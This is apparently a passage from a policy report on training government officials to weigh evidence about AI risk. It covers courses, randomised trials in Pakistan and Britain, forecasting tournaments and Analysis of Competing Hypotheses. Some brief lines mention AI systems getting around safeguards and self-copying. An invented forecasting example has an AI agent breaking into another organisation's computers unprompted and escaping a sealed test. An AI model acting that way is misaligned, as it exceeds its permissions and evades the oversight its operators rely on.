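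An official reading a redacted report about somebody else's model cannot do what a customer can, which is refuse to buy until the supplier hands over its test results. Imperial's outline also lists nothing on choosing between experts who disagree, reading probabilities or experts' interests, although the sessions on AI risks and safety may cover them. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial AI Fundamentals*, a typical session has 90 minutes of teaching and a seminar of 60 to 90 minutes, so the course takes 20 to 24 hours. That is less than a quarter of the time the Princeton students spent learning to map arguments. The college promises participants will learn to evaluate AI's risks and benefits, but describes no test of whether they do.

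By January 2026 the course had reached more than 200 people from ten government departments, according to *AI Fundamentals*, a page by one of its designers. Some took versions written for the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, or for the science and technology department. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that separate training he developed there with a colleague reached over 400 civil servants. It aimed to give them a basic understanding of what frontier models can do, which is close to what an official needs to judge claims about current systems.

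Institute staff are well suited to teach this because they test models before release and have seen some get around safeguards. But their job is also to look for danger. Wallich himself thinks the gap between what AI can do and how well anyone oversees it is still widening. He may well be right, but officials who learn about frontier AI only from people who hold this view would hear few of the sceptics' objections. A department could fix this cheaply by inviting a sceptic to one session.

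In the United States, Stanford HAI, which published the guide to validating claims about AI, also teaches officials. Its *Policymaker Education* lists a multi-day boot camp for congressional staff from both parties, with visits to laboratories and sessions on international security, work and health care. The speakers include academics, technology executives and people from civil society organisations, so staff can at least hear some of them disagree. Other HAI courses are closer to management training. AI Leadership for Public Service teaches government leaders from around the world how to introduce AI responsibly and train their own teams. HAI also worked with the White House budget office and the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing to design a series on AI for federal employees.

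Courses on using AI reach far more people. InnovateUS, an American training programme for public employees, has taught more than 250,000 people, according to Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. That is about 400 times as many as the Imperial and AI Security Institute courses combined, though some InnovateUS learners studied data analysis or design rather than AI. In June 2025, British ministers announced that they would offer all civil servants practical AI training, mainly to speed up everyday work.

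Many public workers taking AI courses need the basics. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes more than 106,000 survey responses that InnovateUS collected before its courses began. Just over half of respondents had never used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and 19% of those non-users did not know whether they were allowed to use it at work.

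Organisers of these courses mostly publish results on time saved and confidence. Rainie and Porumbescu cite 175 state employees in Pennsylvania who reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT. They call the findings on confidence after InnovateUS training encouraging, but acknowledge that training alone does not show whether learning turns into judgement. InnovateUS has set up a research group to look into this, and the group is asking whether the tools change how people do their jobs and improve services for residents.

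Learning to use AI may still help officials judge claims about it. Rainie and Porumbescu describe a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no AI training and used ChatGPT to help write a court report. The worker did not notice that its text understated signs of danger. Officials who learn to catch such errors learn that a fluent text can leave out the most important point, which is just as useful to know when reading a briefing on AI risk. But everyday use can also mislead. An official who has only seen a chatbot summarise minutes, with mistakes, may find it hard to believe that any AI system could break into a well-defended network.

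### Companies and campaigners as teachers

Companies that sell AI pay for some of this teaching. Google Cloud has announced that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, would provide $15 million to train American government workers in AI skills through InnovateUS and the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit. A gift from Google.org also supports HAI's AI Leadership for Public Service. In Pakistan, Alibaba Cloud helped the technology ministry launch a course for senior officials in August 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector* (2026). The course covers AI strategy and governance and is meant to speed up the adoption of AI across government, which would be good for Alibaba's business.

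When companies fund a course, their influence is most likely to show in the choice of subject. Their money does not make the course wrong, and they know a lot about their own products. But a course on how to adopt AI well can be accurate in every detail and still leave participants feeling that whether to adopt it is already settled. To look for this, an official can check whether any session covers a government that decided not to use AI or dropped a system it had bought.

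Organisations without a product to sell also have views. Rainie and Porumbescu open their article with recent alarm about p(doom), then argue that AI is more reasonably seen as a normal technology and that debating possible catastrophe distracts people from practical uses. Many experts would agree, but this is one side of the dispute that officials have to assess. If InnovateUS's courses present it as settled, a very large number of public employees will have heard only that side.

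Campaign groups mostly ask for meetings instead of offering courses. ControlAI, a British group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians since late 2024, including members of both Houses and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The group asks the people it meets to support a public statement in favour of such rules, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had done so.

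ControlAI is trying to change the law, so the number of supporters is a sensible measure of its success. The number does not measure how well supporters understand the argument, and many of them heard it from the same people. The meetings are still useful to a lawmaker who would otherwise have heard only from companies. Officials can get the same benefit, with less risk of adopting the last speaker's view, by asking a campaigner and a company to answer the same written questions.

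### An econometrics course for new officials in Pakistan

A trial in Pakistan has the most detailed results on teaching officials to weigh evidence. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with an academy that prepares recruits for the top ranks of the civil service and admits about 200 of the roughly 15,000 people who sit the entrance exam each year. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen call the recruits deputy ministers, but they are career officials. Those in the trial had just joined and were about 27 on average. Markus Goldstein, in the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, wrongly describes them as well into their careers.

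The academy does not normally let outsiders assign trainees to courses, but the researchers were able to do so in 2020, when the pandemic moved its teaching online. They asked each official to choose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics*, by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, introduces econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to tell causes from coincidences. *Mindsight*, a self-help book by Daniel Siegel, served as a placebo. A lottery then decided who got which book. Officials who chose the econometrics book had a 60% chance of receiving it, while those who chose the self-help book had a 15% chance of receiving the econometrics book instead. The analysis controlled for each official's choice, so that keener students could not make the training look better than it was.

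Each participant wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their assigned book and one applying it to their work. In March 2021 each group met online for about 90 minutes to hear from the writers of the best essays, watch a lecture by their book's author and discuss it. The three best essays in each group won vouchers worth $80 to $150. The workshop also counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements.

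The table shows some of the results. The sums are the public money officials said they would spend on information to help them choose between two school policies. They gave these figures before reading the result of a randomised trial of one of the policies.

| Outcome | Self-help group | Effect of econometrics training |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of quantitative evidence, rated 1 to 5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
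| Would run a randomised trial before launching a policy | 40% | +22 percentage points |
| Public money for the results of a randomised trial | 225,000 rupees | +757,000 rupees |
| Public money for data showing only a correlation | 110,000 rupees | −54,000 rupees |
| Public money for a senior official's advice | 168,000 rupees | No clear change |

A few months after the workshop, the econometrics group also did better on the academy's own exams, which the researchers had not asked for. The group scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher in public policy and 0.8 higher in research methods, enough to put an average student above roughly 69% and 79% of the other group, respectively. Teamwork scores did not change.

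The two school policies, both for a small city in Balochistan, were a treatment programme for intestinal worms and a computer lab in every school. The researchers suggested the computer labs, "given IT is the future", so that anyone eager to please them would lean away from the policy the training favoured. Both groups of officials guessed on average that deworming would raise children's hourly earnings 20 years later by about 5%. They all then read a short summary of a randomised trial that found a 13% rise.

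The econometrics group's estimates moved towards 13% from both below and above, while the self-help group's hardly moved. A few officials in the self-help group moved away from the trial's result or overshot it. Among trained officials who had started below 13%, the share choosing deworming doubled, from about 40% to 80%. Those who had started above 13% had no reason to become keener on deworming, and they did not. This pattern is better evidence of judgement than the survey answers are, because a course that had only made people enthusiastic about deworming would have pushed everyone the same way.

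But the summary that the officials read contained a mistake. It credited dewormed children with "up to 3 additional years of schooling", when the extra two to three years in the original study were years of deworming treatment. The summary also did not mention that the study took place in Kenya. A careful official would want to know whether worms are as common in Balochistan before expecting the same benefit. The researchers measured whether officials moved towards the result of a trial, but not whether anyone questioned it.

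The willingness-to-pay results have weaknesses too, and are less convincing than the exam results. Officials said how much they would spend but did not have to spend it. The question about correlational data also told them that schools with computer labs had done better than schools with deworming, so even someone who values correlations had little reason to pay for the data. Mehmood and colleagues argue that officials were not just giving the expected answers, because their ratings of qualitative evidence and of senior officials' advice did not change. But someone trying to please the teachers of a book about randomised trials would have left those ratings alone as well.

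The draft's introduction reports "essentially no attrition", since the academy supplied much of the data, but a few pages later the draft gives a figure of roughly ten percent, which fits the tables. Of 213 officials, the main analyses include 190 (89%) and the analyses of willingness to pay include 180 (85%). Even the exam results, which came from the academy's records, cover only 190. Drop-out rates were similar in the two groups, so attrition probably did not create the effects, but it could have changed their size. Slides from January 2023, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), report that 190 of 213 took part.

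The slides also report that, a year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely in their official duties to recommend funding for policies that had support from a randomised trial, and recommended three times as much money. Mehmood (2022), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, had already reported the same finding in the abstract for a conference talk the summer before, though the session did not take place. The result concerns only one policy, deworming. The trial's entry in a public registry, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), shows that the comparison involved three funding requests, and the other two, for renovating schools and orphanages, had no trial behind them. The researchers had already shown the officials favourable evidence on deworming.

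The team filed the trial's registry entry in December 2022, after it had written up the main findings, so the entry does not guard against picking the outcomes that look best. The effects are also surprisingly large for a book, two essays and an afternoon online; the Princeton seminar took roughly 100 hours of work to produce a similar gain. Mehmood and colleagues want other researchers to repeat the trial before anyone assumes it would work as well elsewhere.

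A second trial with Pakistani tax officers was designed to test whether training improves judgement or only makes officers more willing to go along with research, a question closer to the needs of someone reading about AI risk. All the officers receive a one-page summary of research showing that reminder letters bring in more tax. For half of them the research is a randomised trial, and for the rest it is a study that found only a correlation. If training improves judgement, trained officers should respond more to the randomised trial than to the correlation. If it only makes them more willing to go along with research, they should respond to both. As of January 2023, the team had collected data from 230 officers but had not yet analysed them.

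This kind of training would help officials judge some claims about AI. For example, a randomised trial can answer whether AI tools make programmers faster. METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is a causal claim that isn't based on a trial, and a trained official would probably notice that. But nobody can run a trial of AI catastrophe. An official who has learned to value weaker evidence less might wrongly dismiss arguments about future systems as worthless, even though weak evidence is all there is and the minister still has to decide.

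### Workshops that pushed officials in opposite directions

The same team then tested workshops about AI, assigning senior Pakistani officials to them at random (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen 2024, *AI Education as State Capacity*). The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to put more money into digitisation. A separate lottery assigned some officials to what the researchers call AI fairness activism, which lowered both their willingness and the funding. Some officials got both kinds of training and some got neither, so the researchers could measure the effect of each.

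On an online platform where citizens rate civil servants' efforts, officials who had taken the AI workshops also received better ratings, especially for handling land disputes, while those in the fairness arm received worse ones. This suggests that the workshops made officials more useful to the public, at least in one area. The ratings don't measure how well officials judged AI, since an official can get better at settling land disputes and still believe everything a supplier claims.

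*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), a registry entry that appears to be for this trial, describes a simpler plan to divide 300 officials equally between a workshop on AI's benefits, a workshop on its dangers and no training. The main outcomes would be how useful officials said AI was for policy and which policies they chose. Neither outcome has a right answer, so neither can show whether officials who became keener on AI, or more wary of it, had become more accurate.

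Suppose an official has to decide whether to fund ten proposals to use AI in government, five sound and five unsound. Before training, the official funds two of the sound proposals and two of the unsound ones, and so makes the right decision on five of the ten.

| Official | Sound proposals funded | Unsound proposals funded | Right decisions out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 | 5 |
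| After a course on AI's benefits | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| After a course on AI's dangers | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After a course that improves judgement | 4 | 1 | 8 |

If researchers recorded only how much the official funded, the course on benefits and the course on dangers would show equally large effects in opposite directions, though neither would have improved the official's decisions on balance. The course that improves judgement would look like a mild version of the course on benefits. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which proposals are sound.

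Both workshops in Pakistan may also have taught officials something true, since people who have never thought about AI may underestimate both how useful it is and how unfair it can be. The trial can't rule this out, but it shows that a government partly chooses its officials' conclusions when it chooses the content of their course. An AI company and a campaign group could each run an honest trial of its own course and find that it worked.

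Officials seem open to quite different kinds of lesson. In *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), junior deputy ministers who were taught about the usefulness of empathy became at least 0.4 standard deviations more altruistic. They donated blood twice as often, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. This is sensible, since a donation is more useful when it meets a specific request. New recruits at an academy that grades them may be unusually ready to absorb what it teaches, and a policy lead with twenty years in a department may be much harder to influence.

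To test a course on AI risk fairly, a department could give officials a mix of alarming and reassuring short arguments, with sound and flawed examples of each. One flawed argument might conclude from a single benchmark that AI will soon replace all scientists. Another might conclude that AI is safe because no disaster has happened yet. A course that only made officials more alarmed would make them more likely to spot the second flaw but less likely to spot the first, so their total score would barely change.

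### Confidence and knowledge in a British trial

The British government has tested one of its own courses in a randomised trial. The Evaluation Academy teaches government analysts to train their colleagues in evaluation, which means working out whether a policy achieved its aims. The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, created the course and ran the trial. Its *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) describes the trial, which included 118 analysts whom departments had nominated because they already had experience of evaluation. The task force gave 63 of them places in July 2025 by lottery and told the other 55 they would get places in November.

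The course lasted five days over two weeks. In the first week, specialists taught each group of participants several modules on subjects such as experiments and value for money. In the second week, the participants taught those modules to each other. Their confidence in delivering training and explaining technical methods rose by about one point on a five-point scale compared with the waiting group. They also said they would feel comfortable asking eight more people across government for advice. They scored slightly higher than the waiting group on a 27-question test about evaluation, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

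The task force thinks that knowledge did not rise much because these analysts already knew the subject. That is plausible and fits the much larger exam gains among the Pakistani recruits, most of whom were learning econometrics for the first time. But the way the task force ran the test may also have hidden an improvement. Participants who had taken the course answered in silence in front of an invigilator, while those on the waiting list got a link by email and had up to four weeks to answer unsupervised, so they could have looked things up. Seven of the 60 analysts counted as trained had also not attended, though the task force found that allowing for this did not change its conclusions.

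The Evaluation Academy would have looked like a complete success if the task force had only asked participants how confident they felt. Confidence is a reasonable aim for this course, because people who are nervous about teaching tend to avoid it. But more confidence without more knowledge would be a bad result for a course on AI risk, because officials would rely more on judgements that had not improved.

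The eight extra contacts may be more useful to an official than the confidence. Someone who doubts a claim in a company's risk report can learn a lot by phoning a colleague in another department who has read a dozen such reports. In-person courses that mix people from different departments seem good at producing these contacts, which is an argument for Imperial's half-days in a classroom over a cheaper online course. An AI course could easily copy the test questions and the invigilator, as long as both groups took the test under the same conditions.

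### Whether training reduces motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means using reasoning to defend what one already wants to believe, and officials have some special reasons to do it. A policy lead who has spent two years defending light regulation of AI will dislike reading that the models are more dangerous than expected, and one who has built a career on warnings about AI will dislike reading that they are less dangerous. Mehmood and colleagues began their econometrics trial because earlier studies had found motivated reasoning to be common among policymakers.

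In one of those studies, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri asked staff of the World Bank and of Britain's development ministry to interpret a small table. Some got a table about whether a skin cream worked, and others got the same kind of table about whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty. Such tables are easy to misread. Suppose that 220 of 300 people who used a cream got better, as did 100 of 120 people who did not use it. More of the cream users recovered, but their recovery rate was lower, at 73% compared with 83%. Staff did better with the skin cream table than with the minimum wage table, and their mistakes on the minimum wage tended to match their political views.

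Giving people more evidence does not necessarily help. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with 954 Danish politicians and found that they misread data that went against their existing attitudes. The researchers expected this to fade as they showed the politicians more evidence, but existing attitudes influenced their reading more. Officials, unlike politicians, are supposed to be impartial, but so were the World Bank staff who made the same mistake. A longer briefing on AI risk may therefore give readers more material from which to pick what suits them.

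Vivalt and Coville studied how policymakers and researchers revise their beliefs. They found that people paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was and responded more to good news than to bad. The first habit matters for reading a report like METR's, because a reader who has it would treat "about twice as fast, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 times" almost the same as a precise doubling.

Attempts to reduce motivated reasoning have had mixed results. When Christensen and Moynihan required politicians to justify their evaluations, as civil servants do every day, the politicians relied more on their existing attitudes, presumably because they put the effort into finding better reasons for the same conclusion. Group discussion looks more promising. When Banuri and colleagues let policy professionals talk through problems together, some of their biases shrank.

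The econometrics training in Pakistan may have helped as well, because trained officials accepted a result that contradicted their first guess and most untrained officials did not. But few people have strong feelings about deworming, so the officials had little motive to resist the result. The largest trial of this kind, reported in *Debiasing policymakers* (Scartascini, 2024), involved about 25,000 people who had enrolled on a course in behavioural economics, the study of how people's decisions depart from strict logic. Those who received the training scored 0.6 standard deviations better on problem-solving and decision-making tasks. That is a large improvement, but the tasks covered biases in general, and someone who has learned to avoid common errors can still make them on a subject they care about.

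A department could check this for AI with the table from the World Bank experiment. Half of the officials on a course would see numbers about a skin cream, and half would see identical numbers about whether companies with outside safety testing had fewer serious incidents. The department would reverse the numbers for some officials, so that the correct answer favoured testing in some tables and counted against it in others. If officials read the skin cream table correctly but misread the safety testing table whenever the answer was unwelcome, more lessons in statistics would probably not help.

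## Teaching forecasting and structured methods of analysis

Anyone who tests a course on judging evidence has to decide what the right answers are. Forecasting mostly avoids this problem because an event either happens by the stated date or doesn't, so researchers have been able to run large trials of short forecasting courses. Intelligence agencies have spent decades teaching analysts fixed procedures for weighing evidence, but hardly anyone checked whether the procedures worked.

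### What the Good Judgment Project taught

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. In an experiment within the tournament, reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the project randomly assigned volunteers to a training module of about 45 minutes or to no training. All the volunteers then forecast whether events would happen, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before January 2012.

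The module taught people to find a set of similar past cases (a comparison class) and use how often the event happened in them (the base rate) as a first estimate. They then averaged estimates from different sources, such as polls, models and expert panels. When news arrived, they revised the forecast by an amount that depended on how informative the news was. Another version taught people to split a question into steps with a decision tree and to imagine more possible futures. In later years the project added a review of mistakes after each question closed.

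### An AI question worked through the steps

Suppose a minister is considering mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents and asks whether a company or government will publicly confirm, during 2027, that an AI agent broke into another organisation's computers without being told to. The figures that follow are invented.

The official looks for a base rate and finds two confirmed cases in the past two years. If cases arrive at random, averaging one a year, the chance of at least one in 2027 is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Counting the same two cases over four years halves the rate and gives 39%. The shorter period better reflects how companies use agents now, but with only two cases, the higher rate could be due to chance.

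Next the official splits the question into three parts. There might be an 80% chance that such a break-in happens, a 75% chance that someone then discovers it and traces it to an agent, and a 70% chance that a company or government confirms it before the deadline. Multiplying these gives 42%. A colleague who has seen none of this says 56%. The average of the four estimates is 50%, which becomes the first forecast.

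By the end of June, no break-in has been confirmed. A 50% chance over a year amounts to a 29% chance in each half, so the forecast for the rest of the year falls to 29%. In July a testing institute reports that a widely sold agent escaped from a sealed test. The official thinks such a report is three times as likely if a confirmed break-in will follow as if none will. That triples the odds from about 0.41 to 1.24, and the forecast rises to 55%.

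The year ends without a confirmed case, but in February 2028 a company admits to a break-in the previous October. The official's forecast failed because of the last step, disclosure, and not because the agents behaved better than expected. One late admission doesn't show that 70% was too high for that step, but several would, and that would matter to a minister deciding on a reporting duty.

### What the tournament found

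The first year began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Most were American, and 83% were men. They chose which questions to answer, and the project paid them for taking part, not for accuracy. Mellers and colleagues used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, this score is double the version described earlier, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average first-year scores by when people made their forecasts.

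| Forecasters | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| In a team, trained in probability | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Training had a real but small effect. Over the first year, it made roughly the difference between always giving a 54% chance to the answer that proved right, which would score 0.42, and always giving it 56%, which would score 0.39. The project repeated the trial in each of four years, and trained forecasters scored 10% to 12% better than untrained ones in the first two and 6% or 7% better in the last two. This shows that less than an hour of teaching can help for about nine months, but not that one lesson helps for four years, because the project revised the module from year to year.

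Working in a team helped more. Team members shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning online. They did better than people who worked alone but could see a summary of others' forecasts, and those people did better than people who worked entirely alone. Teams also had extra lessons in explaining and criticising forecasts, which may account for some of the gain. In the second year, trained and untrained teams had the same score, 0.16, in the last week of a question, though some of the "untrained" people had taken the other module a year earlier. A course may therefore help less in a department whose staff already challenge each other's estimates than in one where staff work alone.

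Mellers and colleagues then put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five teams of their own. These superforecasters scored 0.07 in the last week, and their lead did not shrink as it would have if they had been lucky. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with about 1.6 in ordinary teams.

Untrained people who returned for another year did no better than untrained newcomers, so experience alone counted for little. In most years, people who revisited the same question more often were more accurate, but they chose how often to do so, and later forecasts benefit from later news.

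In the fourth year the project asked trained forecasters which principles they had used for each forecast. Those who said they had used comparison classes were the most accurate, though this may be partly because questions with an obvious comparison class are easier. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the forecasters, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

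*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* offers modest support from outside geopolitics. In the study, 153 business students forecast 52 American college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training slightly reduced their overconfidence and improved their accuracy.

### Trials among government staff

The tournament's volunteers liked forecasting enough to do it for months. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who are more like the officials who read AI risk arguments. The surveys were held at four defence colleges, and more than 90% of most year groups took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members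 spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

A randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier officials had been overconfident, with a chart of the results. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Lower confidence accounted for 91% of the improvement. This is a good result for two minutes of reading, but even this group would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

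The study recommends treating an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than 10%. This suits survey statements, many of which turn out to be true, but it would be bad advice for judging the risk of AI catastrophe. An official who applied it to a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction would end up with a figure that almost no expert believes.

Another finding applies better to AI risk. The survey asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 pairs of questions like this, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. So experts may put the risk of losing control of AI higher when asked how likely people are to lose control than when asked how likely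 they are to keep it. An official can easily ask both questions.

Training that only lowers confidence can also make matters worse. Kelly and Mandel tested a three- to four-hour commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. In one exercise, people choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning it on a spin of a wheel whose odds match their stated confidence. Anyone who prefers the wheel should lower their confidence, and anyone who prefers to bet on their answer should raise it.

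Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges for city populations and underconfident when judging true-or-false statements about those populations. Afterward, their ranges were much better, but they were even more underconfident about the true-or-false statements. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel had no comparison group, but they reasonably conclude that the course taught analysts to be less sure of everything rather than to recognize when they should be sure.

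Whether a department's staff are overconfident or underconfident matters, and may depend on the task. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts that Canadian analysts had written for policymakers. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but were underconfident. People answering a survey in a hurry have nothing at stake, but an analyst who tells a minister that something is nearly certain may have to explain a mistake. An official drafting a brief on AI may be underconfident for the same reason.

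### Whether the skill carries over to AI risk

Tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never longer than 418, so forecasters soon learned how accurate they had been. An official who forecasts an AI catastrophe by 2100 won't learn the result in time to use it.

Forecasters can also follow the method well and still do badly on a rare event. In September 2011 IARPA's forecasters estimated the chance of a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them began at about 20%, the base rate for such clashes in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On a scale where 2 is the worst score, trained teams scored 1.44 on that question and untrained individuals scored 1.31. Training still improved forecasts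 across a hundred questions, but forecasters could not make up for a bad estimate of the risk of human extinction on later questions.

Comparison classes cause even more trouble, because training works best when most people would choose roughly the same class, and the choice of class is a large part of the dispute about AI. No class can include earlier human extinctions, since nobody would be left to count them. Someone might instead count past warnings that a new technology would end civilisation. If there had been 50 and none had come true, a common rule for small samples, which adds one to the successes and two to the total, would put the chance of the next one coming true at 1 in 52, or about 2%. Someone else might count the species that died out after humans arrived, as the worried side did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and get a much higher figure.

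An instructor who gives officials only one comparison class for AI largely determines their answer. The instructor would do better to have them write down two or three, work out what each implies, and say which differences between AI and the past cases matter most. The officials would probably still disagree, but they would know what they disagreed about.

Supporters of forecasting reply that near-term indicators can stand in for the distant question. Forecasts about benchmark scores, reported incidents and new laws can be checked within a year or two. A department can score its staff on these forecasts and see whether events are following the path that the pessimists or the optimists described. The survey of NATO officials partly supports this idea, because officials were overconfident both about facts that researchers could check immediately and about future events. A department could measure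 general overconfidence in an afternoon.

The link between the indicator and the catastrophe is the weak point, because short-term results can't test a forecaster's estimate of it. A forecaster might correctly expect AI systems to start copying themselves to other computers, but would still have to estimate how much that raises the risk of catastrophe. In the forecasting institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk. Forecasting training is therefore most useful for the parts of an AI risk argument that will have answers soon, such as how fast models will improve and whether companies will disclose their mistakes. Ministers often have to act on these parts first.

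### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have relied more on structured methods of analysis. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) write that analysts' standards of good practice developed idiosyncratically. The attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons led Congress to require structured techniques in 2004, and Britain made similar reforms.

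Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who studied words for probability, is one of the best known of these techniques. The analyst lists every possible explanation and all the relevant evidence, then makes a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, rating each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation, and treats the one with the least against it as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion would change if a key piece of evidence were wrong, and lists future events that would support or weaken it.

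The table applies this to METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have been rising faster. The evidence comes from METR and Anthropic, but the ratings are illustrative.

| Evidence | AI is speeding up the research | Computing power is growing faster | Anthropic is tuning its models to the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal figures rule out faster growth in computing power | 0 | −2 | 0 |
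| Anthropic reports that AI considerably speeds up its work | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI cannot yet make major contributions to model training on its own | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Tuning ranks first, although nothing in the table supports it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) criticises ACH for discarding supporting evidence in this way, and for leaving out how likely each explanation was to begin with. The total makes tuning look like the safest conclusion, so it is up to the analyst to notice the empty column. A careful analyst would do so and look for evidence about tuning, and a defender of ACH could say that this is what the table is for.

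The US government's 2009 handbook states that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) "has proved to be a highly effective technique" but cites no evidence. Mandel and colleagues tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to be trained in ACH and use it, and let the rest use any approach they liked. All the analysts judged how likely a captured man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him, such as his language. The correct probabilities were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

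The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random estimates would have been off by 33. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which facts were useful, but among those who used it, this skill was almost unrelated to accuracy.

The analysts' written workings help to explain why. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that only 12% of the ACH group used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52% of the others. About a third of each group picked the right tribe. Only five of the 25 ACH analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day of training, and strict use might give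 different results.

The instructions named all four tribes, so the task also did not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed, which is one of its supposed strengths. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why the method should do better on messier problems, but they did not test that. A later experiment, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, also found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgements.

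Simple arithmetic did far more for accuracy than ACH. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's answers as little as needed to make them total 100%, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the total cut to 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging random numbers also reduced their error, so much of the gain came from pulling extreme guesses towards the middle. But averaging also made the analysts' answers better at ranking the tribes, which it could not do for random numbers.

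An official could copy this in an hour by asking three colleagues, separately, for the probabilities of the same short list of outcomes.

### Trials of debiasing training

Exercises that make people do something differently work better than courses that only describe biases, which have a poor record. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 trial by Morewedge and others in which people played one session of a video game about confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The game measured each player's bias, explained it and let them practise with personal feedback. The reduction in bias lasted at least two months. Researchers have followed up few other debiasing results for that long, though the game tested players on its own kind of puzzle.

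Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested teaching people to turn probabilities into counts, a method that officials could use to interpret AI safety tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 9 of those 10 and 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 59 flagged models, or about 15%, are dangerous, but many people who hear that the test catches 90% of dangerous models will assume that a flagged model is probably dangerous.

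Organisations have also become more modest about what such training can do. *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British advisory organisation, aims to help people make good decisions despite their biases rather than remove those biases. Dhami and colleagues describe a simple exercise that fits this aim. In a 1984 experiment, people became less likely to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way. A policy lead who distrusts METR's estimate because it rests on unpublished data could ask whether they would have accepted the same data if METR had found no acceleration.

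## Hearings, red teams and lay panels that test experts against each other

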